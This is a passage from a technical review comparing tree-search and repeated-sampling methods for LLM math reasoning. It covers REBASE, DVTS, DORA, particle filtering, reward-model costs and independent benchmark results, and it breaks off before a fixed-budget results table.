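REBASE can't compute its softmax until every prefix at the current depth has a score. A branch that finishes a short step has to wait for the longest step in the round, and then for the PRM's scores. In repeated sampling, each solution continues independently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a search runs 32 branches of eight steps each, and that a step has 30 tokens nine times in ten and 150 tokens otherwise. Each round lasts as long as its longest step, and 97% of rounds contain at least one long step, so the search takes about as long as writing 1,170 tokens in sequence. Among 32 independent solutions, the longest typically contains three long steps and has 600 tokens. The search therefore takes nearly twice as long, even before adding the time for scoring. A server that handles many questions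 together can work on other questions while branches wait, so the delay affects each user's waiting time more than total throughput.

This may help to explain why DVTS finished in 253 seconds and beam search in 345 in the timings by Wang and colleagues. If cache sharing alone determined speed, beam search would have been the fastest method, because DVTS splits its tree into subtrees that share less. But the subtrees of DVTS never compare scores with one another, so they don't have to wait for one another if the program runs them independently. The published timings don't separate the effects of waiting and memory, and a measurement that did would show which is worth fixing.

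### Cheaper reward models

The PRM usually takes up a smaller share of the time than of the FLOPs, because it can process all the tokens of a finished step or solution together, which uses the hardware much more efficiently than the policy model's writing of one token after another. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) roughly estimates that 92,160 mathematics solutions took 48 to 60 GPU-hours to write with three policy models and 4 to 6 to score with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Those estimates are for complete solutions in large batches. A search calls the PRM after every step, with less text each time, so its scoring is probably less efficient.

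A smaller PRM would reduce both. If the policy model has N parameters and the PRM has M, REBASE's advantage over majority voting, based on the Llemma-7B figures, is a factor of 6.8/(1 + M/N). The factor is 3.4 if the two models are the same size and 5.6 if the PRM has 1.5 billion parameters. The advantage disappears when the PRM has about 40 billion parameters. This calculation assumes that REBASE's accuracy stays the same, but a smaller PRM may well guide the search less accurately.

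Small reward models also help repeated sampling. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score finished solutions from the 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring 32 solutions added 2.0% to the FLOPs and 0.1% to the time. The scoring model reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it, which helps keep the added compute and time low. On AIME 2025, weighting the votes by these scores raised accuracy from 66.6% to 68.8%, while best-of-n with the same scores reached only 60.8%.

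A model of this kind can't guide a tree search, because it scores only complete solutions. But with it, weighted voting takes only slightly more compute than majority voting. REBASE's sevenfold saving in compute over weighted voting depends on both methods using the same large PRM. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored the 256 Llemma-7B solutions, generating and scoring them would take about 12 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, only 1.4 times the estimate for REBASE with its 34-billion-parameter PRM. Nobody has tested whether the votes would be as accurate.

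Other work reduces the compute needed for scoring during a search. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses two verifiers and describes a way to share most of their computation. Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs that have 28 layers each and differ only in the last four could run the first 24 just once. Together they would then need as much compute as a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion. This is an estimate, since the tested version ran the PRMs separately. The paper also tries probes, which are scoring models with 19 million parameters. One probe would add about 0.3% to the compute of a 7-billion-parameter policy model.

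*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) runs a mechanical logic check before the PRM, which then scores only the steps that pass. If the check rejects 30% of the steps, the compute used for scoring falls by 30%. In the estimate for Llemma-7B, where scoring makes up 83% of the compute, that would save a quarter of the total. The policy model still has to generate the rejected steps, and the check works only for steps in a form that a program can verify.

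Early stopping does not require a tree. Hooper and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Sun et al. that speeds up best-of-n by abandoning solutions whose partial text scores badly. A fair comparison with REBASE should include such a baseline, because it shares one of the search's main advantages.

### Solving or verifying

The reward models discussed so far output a score directly. A generative verifier first writes an analysis of the solution, then gives a verdict. Averaging the verdicts from several analyses makes the score more reliable, but each analysis can be longer than the solution.

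Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this approach with majority voting at equal compute. If the same model writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

$$C(S, V) = S\,(1 + \lambda V)$$

For the fine-tuned verifier, λ was set to 2, based on the maximum lengths allowed. With 32 checks, each solution therefore takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one. On 128 MATH problems solved by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best-of-n with 32 checks matched majority voting with a quarter of the solutions. But when the compute for checks was included, the verifier needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%.

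The reasoning model QwQ-32B showed the same pattern on AIME 2025. Verification needed four times the compute to match majority voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%, which is less than one problem out of 30. The gains were larger on hard problems. On AIME 2024, verification nearly doubled the Llama model's accuracy, at 256 times the compute.

Verification becomes worthwhile at high compute budgets because majority voting stops improving after about 128 solutions in these experiments. Up to that point, generating more solutions is the better use of compute. Singhi and colleagues also fitted how the best split between solutions and checks changes with the compute budget $C$. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so the best split at ten times the budget should have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of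 each.

Montgomery and colleagues added scalar scoring to the comparison. Generating 32 AIME solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Writing one check of each took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶, about 76 times as much as scoring them with their small scoring model. Voting with the small model's scores was more accurate than using written checks for budgets up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, enough for about 35 solutions. At larger budgets, two written checks per solution gave higher accuracy.

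In a tree search, a generative verifier would have to write an analysis after every step. If the verifier is the same size as the policy model and each analysis is as long as the step it examines, the search takes about twice as much compute as generating the policy model's text alone. If each analysis is instead as long as a whole eight-step solution, the search takes nine times as much.

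## Is a softmax over scores the right way to divide the budget?

No theory yet identifies the softmax as the best rule. It gives sensible results when the PRM's scores are informative but unreliable, and in one direct comparison REBASE beat both beam search and DVTS. But the rule does not account for repetition among prefixes, and rounding determines which weaker prefixes survive. It also gives an easy step about as many continuations as a hard one. Several newer methods change one of these features, but most of their published tests do not include REBASE.

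### Four rules on one set of scores

Wang and colleagues describe repeated sampling, beam search, DVTS and REBASE as the same loop. Each method extends its prefixes by one step, scores them, and gives prefix i some number of continuations $B_i$. Only the rule for $B_i$ differs. With a solution budget N, and M continuations for each survivor of a beam search:

- Repeated sampling: $B_i = 1$ for every prefix.
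- Beam search: $B_i = M$ for the N/M highest-scored prefixes and 0 for the rest.
- DVTS: $B_i = M$ for the highest-scored prefix in each of N/M subtrees and 0 for the rest.
- REBASE: $B_i$ is N times the prefix's softmax share, rounded.

The table applies the rules to the eight scores from the earlier worked round, with N = 8, M = 2 and a balance temperature of 0.1. The assignment to subtrees is arbitrary.

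| PRM score | Subtree | Repeated sampling | Beam search | DVTS | REBASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only REBASE uses the size of the gaps between scores. Beam search uses the scores only to rank the prefixes, so it gives the same width to prefixes scored 0.9 and 0.7. DVTS drops the prefix scored 0.7 because it shares a subtree with a better one, and keeps a prefix scored 0.6 in another subtree.

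Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* introduced DVTS after its developers saw entire beam searches continue from one highly scored step. With M = 4 and a budget of 256, DVTS runs 64 separate greedy searches. The team found that beam search did better at small budgets and DVTS at large ones.

In the timed MATH500 experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues chose answers by weighted voting. At a budget of 256, REBASE reached 67.4%, beam search 63.6% and DVTS 62.0%, averaged over five runs. REBASE's lead over beam search is 19 problems out of 500, which is fairly good evidence for using the gaps between scores. Beam search also beat DVTS, whereas Hugging Face found the reverse at large budgets, so their order may depend on the PRM or on how the final answer is chosen.

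### The best split if one correct solution is enough

Wang and colleagues also ask which allocation would be best in theory. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one continuation of prefix i ends in a correct solution. If continuations succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)^{B_i}$$

Because $p_i$ is unknown, they describe it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its mean is $w_i$, which comes from the PRM score, and a parameter κ sets how tightly it clusters around that mean. The score counts as evidence from roughly κ trial continuations. With κ = 10, a mean of 0.9 carries as much weight as nine successes in ten tries.

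Their formula for the expected failure rate implies a simple procedure. After r failed continuations, the expected chance that the next one from the same prefix succeeds is

$$\frac{\kappa\,w_i}{\kappa + r}$$

The best allocation is to assign continuations one at a time, each to the prefix with the highest value of this expression, as if all earlier continuations had failed.

With no trust in the scores (κ near zero), each prefix either always succeeds or never does, so one failure rules it out and a second continuation from it adds nothing. The best rule is to sample one continuation from each of as many prefixes as the budget allows. In a REBASE tree, the number of prefixes at one depth is close to the budget, so this amounts to repeated sampling.

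With full trust (κ very large), failures don't change the estimate, and the whole budget goes to the best prefix.

With partial trust, the allocation is approximately

$$B_i \approx (N + k\kappa)\,w_i - \kappa$$

where k is the number of prefixes and the $w_i$ add up to 1. Wang and colleagues call this a shifted linear rule. Each prefix gets an amount proportional to $w_i$, less a fixed deduction of κ. For weak prefixes the result can be negative, in which case one has to set their widths to zero and divide the budget again among the others.

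Suppose two prefixes have mean success chances of 0.3 and 0.2, and the budget is 8. At κ = 2, the one-at-a-time procedure gives them 5 and 3 continuations. The linear rule gives 5.2 and 2.8, after rescaling the means to 0.6 and 0.4. REBASE would give 6 and 2. The table shows the chance of at least one correct solution under several splits:

| Trust in the scores | 8 and 0 | 6 and 2 | 5 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
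|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (κ near 0) | 30% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Partial (κ = 2) | 70.2% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Full (κ very large) | 94.2% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 90.2% |

At partial trust, the three mixed splits are within half a point of one another. In a case like this, avoiding the extremes matters far more than the exact formula for the split.

### From a linear rule to an exponential one

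Wang and colleagues write that the shifted linear rule closely matches REBASE, but this depends on what $w_i$ stands for. They say only that they normalise the PRM score, though a later proof uses a softmax to do so. If $w_i$ is already a softmax share, a rule linear in $w_i$ will resemble REBASE, but then the analysis assumes the exponential rather than deriving it.

PRM scores are usually meant to estimate the chance of success, so the natural choice is to use them directly as the means. Prefixes scored 0.8 and 0.6 then have weights in the ratio 1.33 to 1 before κ is subtracted, compared with 7.4 to 1 under REBASE.

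The deduction closes much of this gap, because it takes the same amount from strong and weak prefixes. Take the eight scores again, use them as means, and hand out nine continuations, the number REBASE's rounding produces. The one-at-a-time procedure gives these widths:

| κ | Widths, from the highest score to the lowest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 100 | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

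At κ = 10, they are exactly the same as REBASE's. For this set of scores, a balance temperature of 0.1 is reasonable if you think each score is worth about ten trials.

The two rules do not agree for all scores, because the softmax depends on the differences between scores and the Bayesian rule depends on their ratios. With two prefixes and a budget of 8, REBASE splits the budget 6 and 2 whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. At κ = 10, the Bayesian rule gives 5 and 3 for the high pair and 8 and 0 for the low pair, where the better prefix is twice as likely to succeed. If PRM scores are probabilities, REBASE divides the budget too evenly on hard problems, where all the scores are low. No published test has compared the two rules.

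A more basic limitation is that the analysis maximizes the chance of at least one correct solution, which is what pass@n measures, while REBASE chooses its answer by vote. For example, suppose a budget of 8 can go to either of two prefixes. Continuations of prefix X are each right 30% of the time, independently, and the wrong ones all agree on one answer. Continuations of prefix Y are either all right or all wrong, with equal probability. X is better by the analysis's objective, because it yields at least one correct solution 94% of the time, compared with 50% for Y. But the correct answer wins a majority of the eight votes only 6% of the time with X, compared with 50% with Y.

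### Do near-duplicates deserve their share?

Many prefixes express the same idea in slightly different words, so they don't succeed or fail independently, though the analysis so far assumes they do. REBASE gives each of these prefixes a full share of the budget, so an approach gets budget in proportion to how many prefixes follow it.

Suppose six prefixes set up the same equation, a seventh tries a geometric argument, and all seven have the same score. Before rounding, a softmax would give the algebraic approach 10.3 of 12 continuations and the geometric one 1.7. The geometric prefix would need a score 0.18 higher than the others to get as many continuations as the other six combined, since $0.1 \times \ln 6 = 0.18$. Wang and colleagues argue that each approach, which they call a reasoning direction, should count once, which would give each direction 6 continuations here.

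For pass@n, the objection is sound. If six prefixes share one fatal mistake, continuing all of them is little better than continuing one. The formal proof is weaker than this intuition because it measures allocations by $\sum_i w_i \log B_i$, which proportional allocation maximises automatically, rather than by the chance of a correct solution. Wang and colleagues justify this measure by citing the case where the scores are not trusted at all, for which their own result was one continuation per prefix.

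The number of prefixes can be useful evidence in voting, since majority voting relies on correct answers being common. If the algebraic direction is right, the PRM can't tell the two directions apart, and each leads to a single answer, the vote under REBASE is about 10 to 2 for the right answer. Counting each direction once makes it a 6–6 tie. This correction shifts influence from the policy model to the PRM, so whether it helps depends on which is more reliable.

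### DORA

Wang and colleagues implement the correction in DORA, which estimates the directions from embeddings of the prefixes:

1. The program computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between the embeddings of every two prefixes.
2. It computes a uniqueness score for each prefix, $\gamma_i = e^{S_{ii}/T_s} \big/ \sum_j e^{S_{ij}/T_s}$, where $T_s$ is a similarity temperature.
3. It multiplies each REBASE share by $\gamma_i$, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and rounds as before.

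γ is near 1 for a prefix unlike any other and 1/6 for each of six identical prefixes. Wang and colleagues set $T_s$ to 0.01, so prefixes must be nearly identical to count as duplicates. If the six algebraic prefixes have a similarity of 0.99 to one another, each has a γ of 0.35, and together they still get 8.1 of the 12 continuations. At a similarity of 0.95, γ is 0.97 and the allocation hardly changes.

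Rounding can also undo the correction or take it too far. Suppose the lone prefix scores 0.9, the other six are identical and score 0.8 each, and the budget is 8. The six should get 2.15 continuations in total, or about 0.36 each. Ordinary rounding gives each of them zero, so the search drops the direction they represent.

On MATH500 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, DORA reached 68.7% with 64 solutions, against 67.4% for REBASE with 256. The 1.3-point difference is only six or seven problems, so it is safer to say that DORA did about as well with a quarter of the solutions. Wang and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at budgets from 16 to 256. DORA had the highest accuracy in every setting on MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where each AIME result was an average of ten runs. Its lead over REBASE grew with the budget. All the methods ended up with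 similar accuracy on easy MATH problems, but DORA became more accurate than the others on levels 3 to 5.

These results favour the correction over REBASE with a balance temperature of 0.1. Wang and colleagues took that value from the original REBASE experiments, which used a different PRM, and report results for no other value. DORA spreads the budget more widely when a popular direction also scores well, so REBASE might match part of its advantage with a higher balance temperature.

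### Drawing the survivors at random

Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, is an older statistical technique that closely resembles REBASE. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model reasoning with a PRM. The search keeps N prefixes, called particles, extends each by one step and scores them. It then samples N survivors with replacement, using probabilities that depend on the scores. A high-scoring prefix may appear several times among the survivors, while a low-scoring one usually disappears but has some chance of continuing.

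The technique is meant to draw samples from a specific distribution. Imagine that the policy model writes solutions without end, and that after every step someone tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the PRM score. The target is the distribution of the solutions that get heads every time:

$$\text{target}(x) \propto \pi(x) \prod_{t} r_t$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the policy model writes solution x, and $r_t$ is the PRM score after step t. One could sample from this target by tossing the coins, but with eight steps each scored 0.8, only 17% of attempts would survive. Particle filtering reuses the places of rejected prefixes, so their remaining budget is not wasted.

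REBASE makes a similar update, but uses the weight $e^{R/T_b}$ instead of the score and rounds to get the number of children. Rounding breaks the statistical guarantee. In the earlier example with unrounded widths of 1.54 and 0.46, it eliminates the weaker half of the prefixes. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using systematic resampling, which needs only one random number. It lays the unrounded widths end to end on a line of length N and places N evenly spaced marks along it, starting at a random offset. Each prefix gets one child per mark on its segment. A prefix with a width of 0.46 then gets one child 46% of the time, and the total is always N.

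Giannone and colleagues weight each prefix by the exponential of its raw PRM score, which is REBASE's softmax with a balance temperature of 1. In the worked round, rounding removed all selection at that temperature. Drawing prefixes at random with these weights still slightly favors the better ones.

The choice of weight matters more as solutions get longer. Compare two eight-step solutions that the policy model is equally likely to write, one scored 0.8 after every step and the other 0.6. Ignoring rounding, the target distributions favour the better one by these factors:

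| Weight at each step | Factor after eight steps |
|---|---|
| REBASE, $e^{R/0.1}$ | 8.9 million |
| PRM score | 10 |
| Ratio of the new score to the previous one | 1.33 |

The last row shows the standard form from *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026). Each score except the final one appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these cancel and the target is the policy model's probability times the final score. The intermediate scores guide the search but don't change the target. REBASE counts all of them, so a modest preference that persists through a solution becomes overwhelming.

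In a particle filter, the number of copies of a prefix reflects how well its ancestors scored and how often the policy model produced them. DORA's correction removes this information, so a particle filter with this correction would no longer sample from its target distribution. The argument for DORA is that this target may be a poor one.

Puri and colleagues state that the weighted share of correct solutions is an unbiased estimate of the target's accuracy. This can't be literally true when the weights add up to 1, because with a single particle the method returns an ordinary sample from the policy model. The usual guarantee is that the error disappears as the number of particles grows. The published resampling formula also takes a softmax of the weights, although the stated target calls for probabilities proportional to the weights themselves. The two agree if the weights in the formula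 are logarithms.

Sampling exactly from the target may not improve the final answer. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how closely sequential Monte Carlo with a PRM can match its target. In the paper's experiments, the conditions those bounds rely on predicted sampling error well but did not necessarily predict accuracy.

### Tests of particle filtering

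Puri and colleagues compared methods at a budget of 32, all guided or scored by the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Wang and colleagues used. Particle filtering returned the single highest-scored solution. MATH500 results are in per cent, and AIME 2024 results, in brackets, are problems solved out of 30:

| Policy model | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Beam search | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
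| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.0 (2) | 69.2 (2) | 76.2 (5) | 76.6 (4) | 79.3 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 79.6 (6) | 82.6 (4) | 83.0 (4) | 82.8 (5) | 84.6 (7) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.0 (4) | 83.0 (5) | 86.9 (7) | 84.6 (6) | 87.7 (10) |

Particle filtering scored highest each time, by 0.8 to 2.7 points on MATH500 and by one to three problems on AIME. Puri and colleagues report that to match particle filtering at a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not test REBASE, the method most like their own, so the experiment doesn't show whether random draws do better than REBASE's rounding.

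Particle filtering's lead over beam search is also uncertain. Giannone and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the first study, tested both methods on 128 MATH500 problems. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, beam search scored 62.5% and particle filtering 60.2%, a difference of three problems. With the 7-billion-parameter version, particle filtering scored 70.3% and beam search 66.4%, a difference of five problems. Neither difference is large enough to show which method is more accurate.

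### Searching plans and calculations separately

The rules above divide a round's budget among prefixes. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Framework for Adaptive Inference-Time Reasoning*, redefine the step by splitting it into a plan, such as "find the total cost", and an execution, which carries out the calculation. They found that planning is generally harder, but that execution errors are more likely to spread to later steps.

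*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the search, which samples several plans, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best. The search then samples several executions of each surviving plan, scores those and again keeps the best.

To see why this can help, suppose a plan is right half the time, and an execution of a right plan is right 40% of the time. A complete step is then right 20% of the time, so a search that writes four complete steps has a 59% chance of including a right one. A search that writes four plans, picks a right one and executes it four times has an 82% chance, because four plans include a right one 94% of the time and four executions of it include a right one 87% of the time. Both searches write four plans and four executions. The 82% assumes that the reward model always recognises the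 right plan, which is the hard part in practice.

Unlike REBASE, the method can also vary how many candidates it samples at each step. It stops early once enough candidates score above a high threshold, and draws more if every candidate scores below a low threshold. Sampling stopped early on about 80% of steps on GSM8K and about 5% on MATH. The adaptive budget therefore raised accuracy by about 2 points on GSM8K at equal token counts, but often made little difference on MATH.

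With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, dual-phase search without the adaptive budget reached 72.6% accuracy using about 15,600 tokens per problem, while majority voting reached 51.4% with 13,200. Those counts exclude the 32-billion-parameter reward model. Replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy to 65.6%. The paper concludes that the method also beats earlier PRM-guided searches. Its baselines include REBASE with the same reward model, but the paper states no margin over REBASE.

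The thresholds are fixed numbers that someone has to choose. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) proposes learning the decision instead. A small controller sets the search's parameters for the next step based on the mean, maximum and variance of the current PRM scores, estimates of their uncertainty, the depth and the remaining budget. It first learns to imitate a hand-written rule, then improves by reinforcement learning.

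### Cutting the field in half

REBASE can drop a prefix based on a single score. Sequential halving, which Ugadiarov and colleagues use in ReSCALE, their modified AlphaZero-style search, collects more evidence about the remaining candidates between cuts.

With eight candidates for the next step and 24 simulations (descents into the tree), the search runs three rounds of eight simulations. In the first round, each candidate gets one simulation, and the search drops the worst four. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the last two get four each. The winner has then had seven simulations, many of which explored steps further down the tree. The search adds the winning step to the solution and repeats the process from there.

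The ranking score is the sum of the logarithm of the policy model's probability for the step, a random number that makes the initial choice a random sample, and the estimated value multiplied by at least 50. A value difference of 0.1 therefore affects the ranking at least as much as a 148-fold difference in the policy model's probability.

Ugadiarov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and tested it on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Accuracies are averages over several settings of the search, in per cent:

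| Token budget | GSM8K: AlphaZero-style | GSM8K: ReSCALE | Game24: AlphaZero-style | Game24: ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

The original search got worse at large budgets because it kept returning to a few steps and explored the others too little. In a separate GSM8K test with 50 simulations, removing sequential halving from ReSCALE lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the random term lowered it by 1.7.

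ReSCALE avoids the decline but gains little from the extra budget. Between the medium and large budgets on GSM8K, the token count more than doubled and accuracy rose by half a point. The search also commits to one step at a time and produces a single solution, so voting isn't possible. Best-of-n with 32 solutions scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on Game24, so ReSCALE's advantage over it was far larger on Game24. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not compare ReSCALE with REBASE or majority voting.

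## Does tree search beat repeated sampling in independent tests?

Independent tests give mixed results, and few of them include REBASE. In one test, beam search was 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than best-of-n but generated 25% to 32% more text. In the broadest test, which covered 23 mathematics benchmarks but not REBASE, beam search and MCTS generated far more text than best-of-n without being more accurate. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in models, problems and baselines. Most of the tests also count only the policy model's tokens, which favours any method that calls a reward model at every step.

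### Early comparisons

Snell et al. (2024) compared beam search with repeated sampling on MATH, using a PaLM 2 model and the same PRM for both. Beam search was more accurate at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and repeated sampling eventually overtook it. On the easiest problems, a larger budget lowered beam search's accuracy, which suggests that it was finding solutions the PRM scored too highly. Beam search stayed ahead on problems of medium difficulty, and neither method made much progress on the hardest ones.

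Snell et al. chose a method for each problem based on its estimated difficulty. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, this needed a quarter of the extra compute that best-of-n used.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) also varied the models. They found that the best method depended on the policy model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. Tree search tended to do better with small policy models, and best-of-n with large ones. With some PRMs, search was less accurate than majority voting.

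Surveys have since based advice on such findings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends beam search for hard questions with small budgets, and best-of-n for simple tasks with large ones. It also rates REBASE's compute as low and best-of-n's as medium. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the original experiments, where REBASE used 8% to 41% more compute than repeated sampling for the same number of solutions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, concludes that no strategy is best in all cases.

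### A test on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, ran the broadest comparison. Their policy model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics, and their PRM was the 7-billion-parameter one from the same family. The benchmarks ranged from primary-school word problems to AIME. The table gives the average accuracy over all 23 and the total number of tokens the policy model generated:

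| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (10⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 71.4% | 8.2 |
| Best-of-8, by final PRM score | 72.7% | 8.2 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 5.6 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 18.7 |
| Beam search, latest PRM score | 71.8% | 20.2 |
| Beam search, cumulative PRM score | 71.9% | 21.0 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 89.4 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 65.2 |
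| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 8.2 |

No search method was more accurate on average than best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly less accurate either, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as much text as best-of-8, and MCTS eleven times as much. Cinquin and colleagues did not equalise token use across the methods, which should have helped the searches. Repeated sampling could have generated about 20 independent solutions with the tokens beam search used, and 87 with those MCTS used.

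Best-first search did badly for a different reason. It always expands the highest-scored prefix anywhere in the tree, so it can keep returning to short prefixes. Only 53% of its searches reached a final answer.

The significance test compares methods across benchmarks and gives each benchmark equal weight, including one with just 14 questions. A single odd result can also distort an average. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Over the other 22 benchmarks, the two methods were about equally accurate, averaging 73.0% for MCTS and 72.6% for best-of-8, but MCTS used eleven times as many tokens.

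An average over 23 benchmarks can also hide a gain on the hardest ones. On the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, best-of-8 and majority voting each solved 9, MCTS solved 15, and the two versions of beam search solved 11 and 14. This resembles the pattern Snell et al. found, but 60 problems are too few to confirm it. Tree search did not beat best-of-8 on OlympiadBench, a larger set of hard problems, where best-of-8 scored 48.4%, MCTS 47.9% and both beam searches 46.1%.

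### Why the searches gained nothing

The policy model generated at least one correct solution for 79.8% of the problems, so perfect selection would have scored about seven points higher than best-of-8. To see why the PRM failed to select those solutions, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between its scores and whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring these figures shows that the scores accounted for about 25% of the variation in correctness near the end and about 14% ten steps earlier.

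Best-of-n needs only a score for the finished solution, while beam search relies on the weaker early scores. The MCTS in this test also avoided the early scores, because it completed a solution from each new prefix and used the PRM's score for that solution. It had the best average rank of all the searches.

Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates per step than with six, although it generated more than three times as much text. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that samples another candidate only if the expected improvement in score exceeds the cost of generating it. Suppose the best candidate so far scores 0.8, and the next has a one-in-five chance of scoring 0.9 and will otherwise score below 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.02, so at a cost of 0.05 the search stops sampling. This method reached 70.5% with a fixed cost and 71.4% with one that rose during the search,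 both significantly below best-of-8. These results suggest that the early scores were unreliable, since a more thorough search for high-scoring steps should otherwise have helped.

The PRM's scores also correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems, than on the other benchmarks. A PRM that works well on MATH500, the source of most of the evidence for REBASE, may therefore be less reliable on other benchmarks.

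It is unclear how far this result applies to REBASE. Like beam search, REBASE depends on early scores, but it spreads its budget over more prefixes and takes a vote over all the finished solutions, whereas each search in this test returned only one. The test also covers only one policy model and one PRM, and the policy model already solved 87% of MATH problems by majority voting.

### A test where search did better

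Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared best-of-n with several searches, including one of their own, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*. Each model judged its own partial solutions. The program asked it whether the reasoning so far was correct and turned the probability of its yes or no into a score. The table shows averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a set of logic puzzles and a programming benchmark. The token counts are per problem and exclude tokens used for judging.

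| Method | Qwen3-8B | Tokens | Qwen3-14B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 30.7% | 39,300 | 38.8% | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 34.4% | 49,300 | 40.7% | 47,900 |
| MCTS | 35.0% | 110,500 | 41.2% | 115,400 |
| Width-limited tree search | 38.4% | 32,900 | 45.7% | 29,700 |

Beam search beat best-of-n by 3.8 points with the smaller model and 1.9 points with the larger one, but it also generated 25% and 32% more text, respectively, which may explain part of the lead. MCTS scored only about half a point higher than beam search while generating more than twice as much text. Beam search's gains are at most indirect evidence for REBASE, which also relies on step-by-step scores but divides its budget differently.

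The comparison leaves out majority voting and the compute used for judging. The judge is the same size as the policy model, so even if it read each token only once, it would double the compute for both beam search and best-of-n. Majority voting could use that extra compute to generate twice as many solutions.

Width-limited tree search, which Xu and colleagues proposed, was more accurate than beam search and generated 33% to 38% less text. It can return to earlier prefixes, as MCTS can, but it allows only a fixed number of prefixes at each depth. With a limit of four, once four prefixes exist at depth 3, the search can expand only prefixes at depth 3 or deeper. The limit forces the search to go deeper without committing to one round of scores. The search can also stop once enough finished solutions agree, which may explain part of the reduction in text.

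In the same study, tree search also did well with a trained PRM. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, beam search averaged 56.9% over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Best-of-n averaged 54.3% and generated 46% more text. Beam search led by 2.5 to 5.0 points on the mathematics benchmarks and trailed by 0.8 on programming. In the 23-benchmark test by Cinquin and colleagues, by contrast, beam search used more computation because it drew 24 candidates in every round. Their policy model was also much stronger at mathematics.

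### Tests with fixed budgets

Comparisons are easier to interpret when every method stops at the same cost. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave each method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 generated tokens per problem. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model called GenPRM, and every method returned its highest-scored answer. The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three budgets:

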